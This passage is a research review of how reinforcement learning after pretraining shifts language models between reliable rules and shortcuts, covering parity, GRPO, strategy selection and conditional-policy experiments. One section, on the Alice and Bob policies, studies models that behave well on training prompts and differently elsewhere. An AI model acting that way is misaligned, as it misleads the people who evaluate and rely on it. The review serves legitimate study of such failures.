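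When 99% of training sentences carried the capitalisation cue, Llama's accuracy on ordinary sentences was 49%, no better than guessing. Gemma still scored 84% after the same amount of training with the speaker labels, so it had learned to judge sentiment as well as to use the label. The remaining 1% of training sentences had no cue, so neither cue ever pointed to a wrong answer in training. Training therefore put less pressure on these models to give up the shortcut than on the networks of Qiu and colleagues, for which the shortcut regularly failed during training.

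Singh also trained *probes* for both the sentiment and the cue. Probes are simple classifiers that try to predict a feature from a network's activations. They could easily detect the speaker label, but its direction in the activations was almost perpendicular to the sentiment direction. The capitalisation cue's direction overlapped more with the sentiment direction. Singh concludes that a cue does harm when its direction aligns with the task's direction, and that its presence in the activations is not enough.

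Singh's results only partly support this. With the speaker labels as the cue, Llama did 30 percentage points worse on ordinary sentences than on sentences with the cue. On another task, where the cue was shared vocabulary, the difference was only 15 points, although that cue's direction was more closely aligned with the task. A last layer can also add two perpendicular features, so the cue can still influence the answer when the two are at right angles.

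Penalising alignment between the task and cue directions during training raised accuracy on examples where the cue did not help, for both capitalisation and shared vocabulary. The reported gain is exactly 10.0 points for every model and both cues, which is a strange coincidence, and all the runs used a single random seed. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is stronger evidence that small language models can represent a task and a cue side by side than it is that separating their directions removes the shortcut.

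## How reward shifts the balance: the parity experiment

When a model has both a rule and a shortcut, RL can change how often it uses each. Predicting the direction of that change requires knowing how often the model used each strategy before RL and how often each one succeeds. These numbers are hard to obtain for a model trained on ordinary text. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task in which they are easy to measure.

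### Long answers and guesses

Each problem is a string of *d* random bits, written as +1 or −1. The answer is the *parity*, which is the product of all the bits. Qiu and colleagues used similar products, but not over all the bits. A share *p* of the training examples have a long answer, which lists the running product after each bit. The rest give only the final product. For the bits +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the long answer is +1, −1, +1, +1, −1 and the short answer is −1.

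The long answers are easy to learn because each step needs only the previous product and one more bit. The short answers are hard because flipping any single bit changes the result, so knowing only some of the bits doesn't help predict it. Researchers believe that the number of examples standard networks need to learn parity in one step grows exponentially with *d*. With 50 bits, a model learns to write short answers but can only guess the result, so it is correct half the time.

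A guess like this doesn't rely on a cue, so it isn't a shortcut in the sense used so far. But reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so a cue that pointed to the right answer on half of the RL problems would earn the same average reward as the guess. The parity task can therefore still show how reward shifts the balance between a reliable strategy and an unreliable one. The mixture is also visible in this task, because the length of an answer shows which strategy the model used.

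### A threshold at one third

Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on up to 12.8 million examples. At temperature 1, the trained models gave long answers in a share *p* of samples, just as in the training data. The long answers were right, and so were half of the short ones:

accuracy = p × 1 + (1 − p) × ½ = (1 + p) / 2

With p = 0.25 this is 62.5%. The formula matched the models' accuracy at each value of *p* for which the researchers plotted it.

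With greedy decoding, however, models trained with 75% long answers solved every problem, while those trained with 25% did no better than chance. The switch came when the share of long answers, p, was about 1/3, a value that follows from the first two tokens of the answer.

A long answer always starts with the first bit of the problem. A short answer is a guess, so it matches the first bit half the time. The chance that an answer starts with the first bit is therefore p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2. This is more than half, so greedy decoding always writes the first bit. The text so far could now be a complete short answer or the start of a long one, and the chance that the model continues is

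p / ((1 + p) / 2) = 2p / (1 + p)

This exceeds one half only if *p* is greater than 1/3. Below that, greedy decoding stops after one token and gives the first bit as the answer to every problem.

| Share of long answers | Accuracy at temperature 1 | Chance of continuing after the first bit | Greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 65% | 46% | 50% |
| 40% | 70% | 57% | 100% |
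| 75% | 87.5% | 86% | 100% |

Greedy decoding can therefore completely hide a rule that the model applies in a quarter of its samples (p = 0.25). The rule is easy to recover without further training, because a majority vote among 65 samples would give the right answer about 98% of the time.

### What RL did

With d = 50 and p = 0.25, greedy accuracy was still about 50% after roughly ten million training examples. The researchers then switched to GRPO, with four sampled answers per problem and a reward for a correct final answer. Greedy accuracy rose to 100% after a tiny fraction of the number of samples used in pre-training, and greedy answers grew from one token to 50.

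The jump in greedy accuracy exaggerates how much the model changed. To cross the threshold, *p* only has to rise from 25% to just over 33%, which raises accuracy at temperature 1 from 62.5% to 66.7%. RL made the model use an existing procedure more often, but someone who saw only greedy answers might conclude that RL had taught it to compute parity.

The process is easy to follow in STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a simpler RL method. In each round, the model answers a set of problems, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. Out of 1,000 answers with p = 0.25, about 250 are long and correct, 375 are short and correct, and 375 are short and wrong. Long answers therefore make up 250 of the 625 correct answers, or 40%. If the model reproduces this proportion, the next round raises it to 57%, and the following round to 73%.

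These percentages correspond to odds (the ratio of long answers to short ones) of 1/3, 2/3, 4/3 and 8/3. The odds double each round because a long answer is twice as likely to pass the filter as a guess. Even if only 1% of the model's answers are long at first, six rounds bring *p* above 1/3.

Tsilivis and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, an older method that makes answers more likely in proportion to their reward. All three methods worked at most sampling temperatures, except that STaR training became unstable at high temperatures when the reward checked only the final answer.

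### Starting too early

RL sometimes failed when the researchers began it too soon. Before a model has learned to multiply the bits reliably, its long answers are no more accurate than guesses, so reward does not favor them. In some failed runs, the answers still became longer but no more accurate, so longer answers after RL are weak evidence that a model has started to use the rule.

The model needed longer to learn from the long answers when they were rarer in pre-training. With p = 0.1, RL usually succeeded after 20,000 pre-training updates. With p = 0.05, it was unreliable at that point but succeeded more often after 50,000.

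Very long pre-training can remove the advantage of long answers in a different way. On strings of only 11 or 12 bits, some models eventually learned to compute parity in a single step. Their short answers were then correct too, so the two formats earned similar rewards.

Sampling temperature also affects how reliable the long answers are. In one version of the experiment, each step of the training examples had a 10% chance of being wrong. With 50 bits, a model that reproduced these errors would get the final answer right almost exactly half the time, no better than guessing. Halving the temperature would raise the accuracy of each step from 90% to 98.8%, and the accuracy of the final answer to about 65%. This may explain why RL could still succeed on such data, although it tolerated high temperatures less well than with clean examples.

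### The two theorems

Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of these results for a much simpler model. It is a chain of linear predictors, with one for each position in the answer and another that determines whether to stop.

Their first theorem concerns pre-training. After a number of updates that grows only polynomially with *d*, the model gives the long, correct answer with probability close to *p* and the short, correct one with probability close to (1 − p)/2. If *p* is below 1/3, greedy decoding does no better than chance.

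The second theorem adds STaR, with a reward that checks every step of an answer. It shows that the odds of a long answer roughly double each round, so the number of rounds needed grows only with log((1 − p)/p). Total training therefore still grows only polynomially even if long answers become quite rare as *d* increases, for example with p = 1/d². The guarantee no longer holds if they become exponentially rare.

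The proof assumes a model that can only guess when it gives a short answer, because its linear predictor for the first token cannot represent the parity of the whole string. A transformer can represent parity and seems to fail only because learning it would take too many examples. The theorem also covers STaR rather than GRPO, and it starts each round with a fresh model instead of continuing to train the old one.

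### Multiplication and school mathematics

The researchers tested the same idea on multiplication by training a GPT-2 network from scratch to multiply numbers with four, five or seven digits. Long answers included the steps of the schoolbook method, while short ones gave only the product. When few examples had long answers, greedy accuracy stayed near zero, but accuracy at temperature 1 sometimes jumped to about *p*. RL then quickly improved greedy accuracy, in some cases from almost zero to 100%.

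The threshold here was close to 50% rather than a third. This makes sense because a short answer starts with a special marker, so the model chooses between the two formats before it writes any digits. In the parity task, the guesses split between +1 and −1, which gave the long answers an advantage at the first token.

Guessing is also almost never rewarded in multiplication. The chance of guessing the product of two five-digit numbers is about one in ten billion, so nearly every answer that passes the filter is long. But RL can't help until some long answers are correct. With seven-digit numbers and p = 0.1, the model failed to learn from the long examples in all three runs, so RL had no correct long answers to reinforce.

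For a more realistic test, Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on GSM8K, keeping the written reasoning in only 5% of the examples. This model did worse than one trained with reasoning in every example, but GRPO soon closed the gap, and the answers became longer.

One of the problems printed in the paper shows how noisy this process can be. The task is to find the age of a girl named Harriet, and the correct answer is 13. At the first step of GRPO, only one of the model's 32 answers was correct, and its reasoning section contained just "could not solve the problem". The only answer that worked through the problem at any length was wrong and received the lowest reward, so the update from this group favoured guessing. Reward can still favour reasoning over many problems, as long as reasoning succeeds more often than guessing on average.

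The Llama results fit the parity account less well than the multiplication results do. The model kept improving after it had caught up with the one trained on full reasoning, and its later answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. It was probably drawing on its pre-training. Similar tests on MATH are even harder to interpret, because the researchers believe the models' developers trained them heavily on that dataset before releasing them.

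### When the shortcut wins

The doubling in the parity task is a special case of a more general rule. Let *a* be the success rate of the rule, *b* that of the shortcut, and *p* the share of answers that come from the rule. If training keeps only the correct answers and the model reproduces the proportions in what remains, the new odds are

pa / ((1 − p)b) = (p / (1 − p)) × (a / b)

Each round multiplies the odds by *a/b*. The filter favours whichever strategy succeeds more often on the RL problems, whether or not that strategy is the rule.

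Suppose the rule takes five steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the shortcut uses a cue that gives the right answer on 70% of the RL problems. The rule succeeds 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, so the odds of the model using the rule rather than the shortcut are multiplied by 0.84 in each round. A model that starts by using both equally often will use the rule for 15% of its answers after ten rounds. If each step is 95% reliable, the rule succeeds 77% of the time, and its share rises to 73% over the same ten rounds. The break-even reliability per step is 93.1% for a five-step rule and 96.5% for a ten-step rule, so longer problems favour the shortcut unless the cue also becomes less reliable.

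The calculation assumes that the model cannot tell whether the cue is right on a particular problem. If it can, it may learn to use a different strategy for each kind of problem. The calculation also assumes that the success rates stay fixed, but practice may make the rule more reliable. A rule that starts with a 90% success rate per step could still win if that rate passed 93.1% before the shortcut took over.

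The reward can also shift the balance. In another parity experiment, with 15 bits, Tsilivis and colleagues added a third kind of answer, half as long, that skipped every other product, and they subtracted up to about 0.4 from the reward for long answers. A correct full-length answer then earned about 0.6, while a guess earned 0.47 on average, so full-length answers had to be right at least 87% of the time to earn more than guessing. With this penalty, RL failed when it started early in pre-training but succeeded when it started later, after the model had learned the half-length answers, which could earn about 0.79.

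The odds rule also makes a prediction about Qin and colleagues' synthetic task, where the cue is right on only 5% of steps in the RL problems. Suppose their model chose between the rule and the cue at each step, using the rule 87.6% of the time. Keeping only fully correct answers would raise that share to 99.3% in one round, and accuracy from 40% to about 95%. GRPO works differently from this filter, and gaps in the state table could also limit the gain. But if accuracy on new problems stayed far below 95% after hundreds of GRPO updates, that would be evidence against this kind of mixture.

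### How GRPO differs from filtering

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO as a competition between different kinds of answers to the same prompt. They distinguished good answers from bad ones and let an unreliable checker reward each kind at a different rate. If we replace good and bad answers with the rule and the shortcut, their equation for large groups and small updates becomes

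change in log odds ∝ p(1 − p)(a − b) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As with filtering, the rule gains if *a* is greater than *b*. However, filtering multiplies the odds by the same factor in every round, while GRPO slows down when either strategy is rare. With the parity success rates of 100% and 50%, the log odds rise about 29 times more slowly when the rule produces 1% of answers than when it produces half.

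Small groups make a rare strategy even harder to learn. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 96% of groups of four contain only wrong answers and so give GRPO no signal. Clay and colleagues found that fine-tuning before RL can help. With RL alone, the share of samples in which one small model produced their film quotation rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. When fine-tuning first raised that share to 8%, RL then increased it to 92.5%.

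This explains the early failures in multiplication, where almost every answer was wrong, but not those in parity. Guesses at parity are right half the time, so even an untrained model produces many groups with mixed rewards. The early failures in parity occur because long and short answers are equally likely to be right.

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and deliberately corrupting the reward. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. These were the results after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs:

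| Correct programs rewarded | Incorrect programs rewarded | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The direction changed where the equation predicts, although the researchers report only one setting on the losing side. They also argue that any positive difference leads to the same final accuracy, but at different speeds. Their experiment doesn't settle this because the accuracies were still far apart when training stopped.

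A model can change even when reward rates are equal. Clay and colleagues gave an OLMo 3 model random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%. Random rewards favour no answer on average, but answers that the model samples more often receive more of them.

Even when the rule succeeds more often overall, the way GRPO scales its rewards can tip a close contest towards the shortcut. Return to the five-step rule at 95% per step, which succeeds 77% of the time, and the cue that is right on 70% of problems. Suppose the model uses each for half its answers. On the agreement items, the rule does 23 points worse than the cue, and on the conflict items it does 77 points better. The average is a 7-point advantage for the rule. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, which for large groups is 0.317 on agreement items and 0.487 on conflict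 items:

0.7 × (−0.226 / 0.317) + 0.3 × (0.774 / 0.487) ≈ −0.02

The shortcut now has a slight advantage because dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to the agreement items, where most answers are correct and the standard deviation is smaller. By the same calculation, the rule has the advantage once it produces more than about 59% of the answers, so the starting mixture can determine which strategy prevails.

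### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Without anything to hold it back, a strategy with even a small advantage should eventually take over. Many RL set-ups therefore include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Clay and colleagues write the usual objective in a form equivalent to maximising

average reward − c × D(new model, starting model)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. Tsilivis and colleagues used no such penalty in their GRPO runs, and Rad and colleagues left it out of their coding experiment.

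If training can change only how often the model uses each strategy, the best odds under this objective are the starting odds multiplied by e^((a − b)/c). In the parity task, a − b is 0.5, so if p starts at 25%, it would rise to about 48% under a penalty with c = 0.5 and to 98% with c = 0.1. More training would not raise p further, because the penalty would then increase by more than the reward. Rad and colleagues find the same kind of balance point in their equation for GRPO.

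A penalty can therefore make a mixture permanent and preserve a rule that would otherwise disappear. With the weaker five-step rule, which succeeds 59% of the time against the cue's 70%, a model that starts with equal shares and c = 0.1 would settle at about 25% rule and 75% shortcut. The penalty slows the loss of the rule, but the reward still favours the shortcut.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO converges to a success rate higher than the starting model's. The success rate can rise even as the model relies more on the shortcut. In the example just given, accuracy on the RL problems rises from 64.5% to 67.3% while the rule's share of the answers halves.

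## Matching strategies to problems or to labels

The odds rule from the parity experiment treats a model's choice of strategy as a single number that applies to every problem. If the prompt indicates which strategy will work, RL can instead teach the model to match strategies to problems. The result depends on which prompts are in the RL data and what they have in common with the prompts that aren't.

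### One problem, forwards and backwards

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic in GF(11), a number system with only the numbers 0 to 10. Results wrap round at 11, so 10 + 3 = 2. Each prompt renames the numbers at random to stop the model from relying on mathematics it already knew. In one example, 7 becomes "e10" and 3 becomes "e2". The model has to translate the symbols into numbers, calculate, and translate the answer back.

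An *evaluation problem* gives a starting number and a list of steps, and asks for the result. In ordinary numbers, one of the printed problems starts at 7, adds 3, adds 10 and multiplies by 4. *Forward reasoning* applies the steps in order:

7 → 10 → 9 → 3

*Backward reasoning* calls the unknown result *x* and undoes the steps, starting with the last. Multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4, because 4 × 3 = 12, which wraps round to 1. This leads to an equation:

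3x − 10 − 3 = 7, so 3x = 20 = 9, so x = 9 × 4 = 36 = 3

An *inversion problem* gives the result and asks for the starting number. Suppose the same three steps turn an unknown number x into 3. Backward reasoning is easier here because it only involves undoing each step, which gives 3 × 3 = 9, 9 − 10 = 10 and 10 − 3 = 7. Forward reasoning requires carrying x through every step, which gives 4x + 8 = 3, then 4x = 6, and then x = 7.

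Both strategies are rules, because each gives the right answer to either kind of problem if the model makes no mistakes. But a small model makes many more mistakes when it has to do algebra.

### Three ways to reach 80%, and what RL did to each

The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the model on 2,048 solved problems with two to five steps. They trained one version only on forward solutions and another only on backward ones. For the mixed version, they chose one of the two strategies at random for each problem.

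All three models scored about 80% on new problems of the same length. The forward-only model solved nearly all evaluation problems and 60–65% of inversion problems. The backward-only model solved nearly all inversion problems and 55–60% of evaluation problems. The mixed model picked a strategy at random, so it used the better one for either kind of problem half the time. It was almost always right when it did and right about 60% of the time when it didn't, which averages to about 80%.

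The researchers then ran GRPO on 1,024 problems with six to nine steps, rewarding only the final answer. The mixed model rose to at least 95%, while the forward-only model levelled off near 60% and the backward-only model near 50%. They also tried GRPO on problems as short as those in SFT. The table gives the accuracy of each model on the longer problems:

| Model | Problem type | After SFT | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
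|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward only | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Mixed | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Mixed | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

On problems this long, the less natural strategy is almost useless. The forward-only model got 10.7% of the inversion problems right, and blind guessing among 11 numbers would get 9%. RL didn't help, even though at that success rate about 60% of groups of eight contain a correct answer to reward. Most of those answers were probably lucky guesses, and reinforcing a lucky guess on one problem doesn't help the model solve others.

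### Selecting a strategy and improving it

Krishnamurthy and colleagues distinguish two ways RL can change a model. *Strategy selection* changes which strategy the model uses on which problem, and *strategy improvement* makes the model carry out a strategy more accurately.

To follow both during training, they wrote a rule-based classifier that labels each written solution as forward or backward. This is easier than in ordinary mathematics because the SFT examples use phrases like "Apply Step 1" for forward solutions and "Undo Step 3" for backward ones. A failed solution suggests poor execution if it used the natural strategy and a poor choice if it used the other. The mixed model learned to match strategies to problems within about 40 updates, but its failures with the natural strategy kept declining well after that.

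The two effects are harder to separate in the final score. As a rough estimate, one can take the single-strategy models' accuracies as a measure of skill, and suppose that a model either chooses at random or always chooses the natural strategy. With equal numbers of both problem types, it would then score:

| | Random choice | Natural strategy every time |
|---|---|---|
| Skill after SFT | 39.7% | 68.0% |
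| Skill after RL on 6–9 steps | 54.5% | 97.7% |

The actual mixed model went from 47.0% to 95.7%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call selection the largest driver of performance in their experiments, but the table suggests that this depends on how one counts. Selection adds about 28 points if it comes before improvement and 43 if it comes after. Improvement adds about 30 points if it comes after selection and 15 if it comes before. Since selection finished first in training, the two contributions look about equal. (The estimate ignores the fact that the mixed model saw only about half as many examples of each strategy.)

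RL on the short problems taught the mixed model little beyond which strategy to choose. Its accuracy on long evaluation problems rose to 91.5%, level with the forward-only model after the same training. On long inversion problems it reached only 32.2%, because it was still poor at the backward reasoning it chose. The backward-only model, which had no choice to make, scored 25.6% after the same training. Backward reasoning became reliable only after RL on harder problems.

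In runs where 75% or 90% of the RL problems were evaluation problems, the share of forward solutions rose to match, and accuracy was still nearly perfect. This is further evidence of selection, because a model that had come to prefer forward reasoning everywhere would have scored at most about 90% on the more lopsided set. When the two types were equally common, the share of forward solutions stayed near half while accuracy doubled, so counting strategies alone would have shown no change.

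RL doesn't always produce this result. With a learning rate five times higher, the mixed model ended up with an average reward of 51–54% in three of four configurations, about what a model would earn by using a single strategy for everything. The researchers don't report which strategies the model used in those runs, so it may have failed in some other way.

### Does RL need strategies to choose from?

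In these experiments, RL never gave a single-strategy model the missing strategy. It also failed to teach the model to solve chains of three to five problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem, unless SFT had included chains of two. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with other work in which RL did teach a model to combine skills it already had. Their runs were short and used one small model, so they show only that RL can fail to find a new strategy.

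If RL mostly selects, more varied SFT examples should improve results after RL. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested this by choosing either varied or similar solutions from the same pool of correct ones. They compared solutions by the types and order of their reasoning steps, which a program extracted from the text. Both conditions used the same number of examples and the same RL recipe.

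On a large collection of automatically generated puzzles, OLMo3-7B did better after RL if it had first been trained on the varied examples. On kinds of puzzle that were absent from SFT, it scored 16.9 points higher at pass@8. Overall, the model trained on varied solutions solved 1,133 questions that the other missed, and the reverse was true for 53. These were single runs, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

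The proposed explanation is that varied examples give GRPO more groups containing both right and wrong answers. In a separate comparison on 64 mathematics prompts, the model trained on varied solutions produced such groups for 35 prompts, and the other model did so for 30. This difference of five prompts is weak support for the explanation. The measure of variety can also reflect differences in wording, so the benefit may not come entirely from having more strategies.

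RL can also bring out strategies that are hard to find before training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-14B before and after RL on mathematics, using 16 responses to each of 240 questions. A language model described the approach in each response and grouped the descriptions. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as one would expect from selection. But 12.7% of the responses after RL used an approach absent from the base model's responses to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the responses after RL used binary search.

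This doesn't establish that RL created the new approaches, because 16 samples have a 44% chance of missing an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time.

### Settling on one format

Selection can preserve just one strategy. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models from scratch on mathematical text and on solved problems in three recognisable formats. TinyGSM solves each problem with a Python function, OpenMathInstruct1 puts code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary written explanations. They then trained the models with PPO, another RL method, on the grade-school problems in GSM8K.

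In less than one pass through the RL data, a model with 150 million weights came to write nearly all its solutions in the TinyGSM format. This change coincided with the largest gain in accuracy. Unlike in the finite-field task, a model may gain little here from switching formats between problems. GSM8K problems resemble one another, and if one format works best on nearly all of them, using it everywhere sacrifices almost no accuracy. However, pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training, so some problems may have been easier to solve in another format.

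RL did not always move a model to its most common format, or to its most accurate one. One small model started with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and RL moved it to TinyGSM. A second model had twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in its pre-training data. Its starting shares were similar and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but RL moved it to OpenMathInstruct1. It ended up less accurate than the first model, and its performance deteriorated further towards the end of training.

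If success rates stayed fixed, the odds rule would predict that both models move to TinyGSM. The model with a billion weights instead moved to ordinary written explanations, even though this format was initially its rarest and less accurate than TinyGSM. A change in success rates during RL might explain this move. The model finished with higher accuracy than the smaller model had reached. Why the smaller model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 is less clear, since its accuracy fell.

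A stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model preserved some of the written explanations in the 150-million-parameter model's outputs. First-attempt accuracy was about the same as with the weaker penalty, and pass@64 remained stable, so keeping a second format did little harm to performance in this case.

### Alice and Bob

In the finite-field task, what the problem required determined which strategy was easier. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) made the choice of strategy depend on a label unrelated to the question. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Easy collection.

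In RL, a *policy* is a way of responding to prompts. The researchers wrote example answers for two policies, named Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Both are *conditional policies* because their behaviour depends on the label. Each answer starts with the policy's name, as in "I am Alice, the answer is [B]", and a refusal has 0 in the brackets.

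SFT used 375 questions, each paired with both labels and both policies, making 1,500 examples. Afterwards, the model named each policy about half the time. When the researchers supplied the name, the model mostly followed that policy.

They then ran GRPO only on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the name. Bob refuses these questions and earns nothing, so the model learned to answer as Alice. But it now answered as Alice under label B too, and Alice refuses those questions. Accuracy under label B fell to zero in all four models they tested:

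| Model | Label A, before and after RL | Label B, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.0% → 63.0% | 40.4% → 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0.0% |

When the researchers trained on label B instead, the result was reversed. The near doubling for Gemma 3 27B would be expected if Alice's share of the answers rose from half to all and nothing else changed. The smallest model's score rose by less, which the researchers attribute to greedy decoding. In preliminary runs at temperature 1, it rose from 30% to 60%.

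RL probably did not destroy the ability to answer the questions, because the same model answered identical questions under label A. A variant without refusals supports this. In this variant, the unhelpful policy gives the letter after the correct one (C for B, A for D), and a model can only do this reliably if it can identify the correct answer. RL on label A raised accuracy under label A from 40% to 65% and lowered it under label B from 40% to 15%. If the model still identifies the correct letter 65% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other three, shifting each answer by one letter would make about 12% of its answers correct by accident, which is close to the observed 15%.

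The label doesn't have to be an explicit tag. In another variant, Alice answered science questions from ARC-Easy and refused reading-comprehension questions from RACE-Middle, while Bob did the reverse. RL on the reading questions raised accuracy on them from 17.2% to 34.3% and reduced accuracy on the science questions from 36.5% to zero.

The policies don't need names either. The researchers trained a Gemma 4 model to answer under label A when it reasoned in English and under label B when it reasoned in Chinese. After RL on label B with a reward that never depended on the language, the model reasoned in Chinese on 95% of the questions with label A, up from 40%, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 55% to 11%.

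### Why the weight moves to one policy

Barzdukas and colleagues support their explanation with a small mathematical model. The probability of a response *y* to a prompt *x* is a weighted average over fixed policies:

π(y | x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

Training can change only the weights *wᵢ*, which come from adjustable scores ηᵢ in the same way that a language model's token probabilities come from its scores. If policy *i* earns an average reward rᵢ on the training prompts, and R is the average over the whole mixture, following the gradient changes the scores at the rate

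dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

A policy gains weight if it earns more than the mixture's average reward. The researchers prove that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward eventually goes to zero. For two policies with weights *p* and 1 − *p*, the log odds change at the rate 2*p*(1 − *p*)(r₁ − r₂). This has the same form as the earlier GRPO equation, but without the division by the standard deviation.

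Their other result is that when policies tie for the highest reward, one that starts with more weight keeps increasing its lead over the others. Suppose SFT had included a third policy, which answered every question whatever the label. On prompts with label A, it would earn the same reward as Alice. If Alice had started with twice its weight, RL on label A would have widened her lead, even though the third policy is better for label B.

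The proof assumes that the policies themselves stay fixed, which real training doesn't guarantee. For example, a network could also learn to answer as Alice under label B. The experiments suggest that this did not happen, but they leave open how much of Bob's behaviour remained, because after RL the researchers evaluated answers the model generated from the prompt alone. Beginning the model's answer to a label B question with "I am Bob" would test directly whether the old behaviour was still available.

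A larger version of the experiment used 20 policies, each of which answered under three of six labels. RL on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under all three, and accuracy under the other labels fell to zero. In another experiment, the labels were years, and three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. RL on questions labelled 2025 and then 2026 improved accuracy for those years, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. This result was largely built into the design, since none of the policies answered questions for 2027.

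Barzdukas and colleagues ran these experiments because they worried that a model might behave well in training and differently in use. They describe their construction as deliberately artificial and say that it may not resemble natural failures. They wrote the policies themselves, and no policy in the Alice and Bob experiment answered under both labels. The experiments show that RL can improve a model on its training prompts and ruin it on others that require the same ability, but they provide no evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a mixture.

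### Relevant features and missing prompts

The finite-field model learned to use a relevant distinction, since inversion problems really are easier to solve backwards, but the labels A and B give no information about the science questions that follow them. This difference in relevance does not necessarily explain why RL gave a good result in the first case and a bad one in the second.

But a reward for correct answers contains no information about relevance. The experiments also differed in their RL data. Krishnamurthy and colleagues always included both types of problem, so a model that reasoned forwards everywhere lost reward on the inversion problems. In the Alice and Bob experiment, the RL data contained only one label, so the model lost no reward by answering as Alice everywhere.

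A theoretical result from Cheng and colleagues helps to explain why a preference learned on one set of prompts spreads to others. In their simplified model, a network first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and its internal description of each prompt stays fixed during training. With two strategies and a single training prompt, their formula for a new prompt reduces to

new odds = starting odds × (growth in odds on the training prompt)ᶜ

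where *c* measures how far the network's descriptions of the two prompts overlap. Suppose RL raises the odds of answering as Alice from 1 to 99 on a question with label A. The same question with label B differs by only one letter, so *c* might be 0.9. The odds there would rise to about 63, and the model would answer as Alice 98% of the time. With no overlap, the odds would stay at 1.

Real networks change their internal descriptions as they train, so the formula is at best an approximation. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on the same mathematics problems moved a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. This fits the theory, in which the outcome depends on the model's starting preferences and the overlap between prompts, but it also fits other explanations.

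The theory suggests two experiments that would separate the effect of a distinction's relevance from the effect of leaving prompts out of training. One is to train the mixed finite-field model with RL on evaluation problems alone. Evaluation and inversion prompts share most of their wording, so the preference for forward reasoning could spread to inversion problems and ruin the model's accuracy on them, even though the distinction is relevant. The other is to train the Alice and Bob model on both labels. Training would then reward answering as Alice under A and as Bob under B, and the model could score well on both while depending entirely on a meaningless tag.

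## When reinforcement learning strengthens the shortcut

Before RL began, the researchers had trained the Alice and Bob models to depend on a label. *Spurious Tool Use*, by Yang and colleagues, started with a model that ignored such labels almost completely, and the model learned to follow them during RL.

The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could use a web search and a Python interpreter. The training set combined 500 factual questions from Natural Questions with 500 mathematics problems from DeepMath. Factual questions often call for a search, while mathematics may call for Python. In each run, the researchers added one tag to every factual question and to none of the mathematics problems. The tag was a source label ("WEB_INDEX_742"), the word "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. None of these tags affected whether a question needed a search. The researchers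 then trained the model with GRPO for 30 updates, rewarding only correct final answers.

### The same problem with and without the tag

Yang and colleagues tested the model on new DeepMath problems and grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They gave it each problem twice, once with the tag and once without. Since the two versions were otherwise identical, any consistent difference in how often the model searched must have come from the tag.

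| Tag used in training | Test problems | Searches, without → with tag | Accuracy, without → with tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEB_INDEX | GSM8K | 0.9% → 40.1% | 84.4% → 83.0% |
| WEB_INDEX | DeepMath | 2.7% → 22.6% | 54.0% → 53.4% |
| REFERENCE | GSM8K | 1.2% → 21.3% | 89.2% → 86.4% |
| REFERENCE | DeepMath | 1.8% → 9.5% | 57.8% → 56.4% |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 0.0% → 9.5% | 93.4% → 81.6% |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 1.7% → 23.4% | 57.4% → 48.8% |

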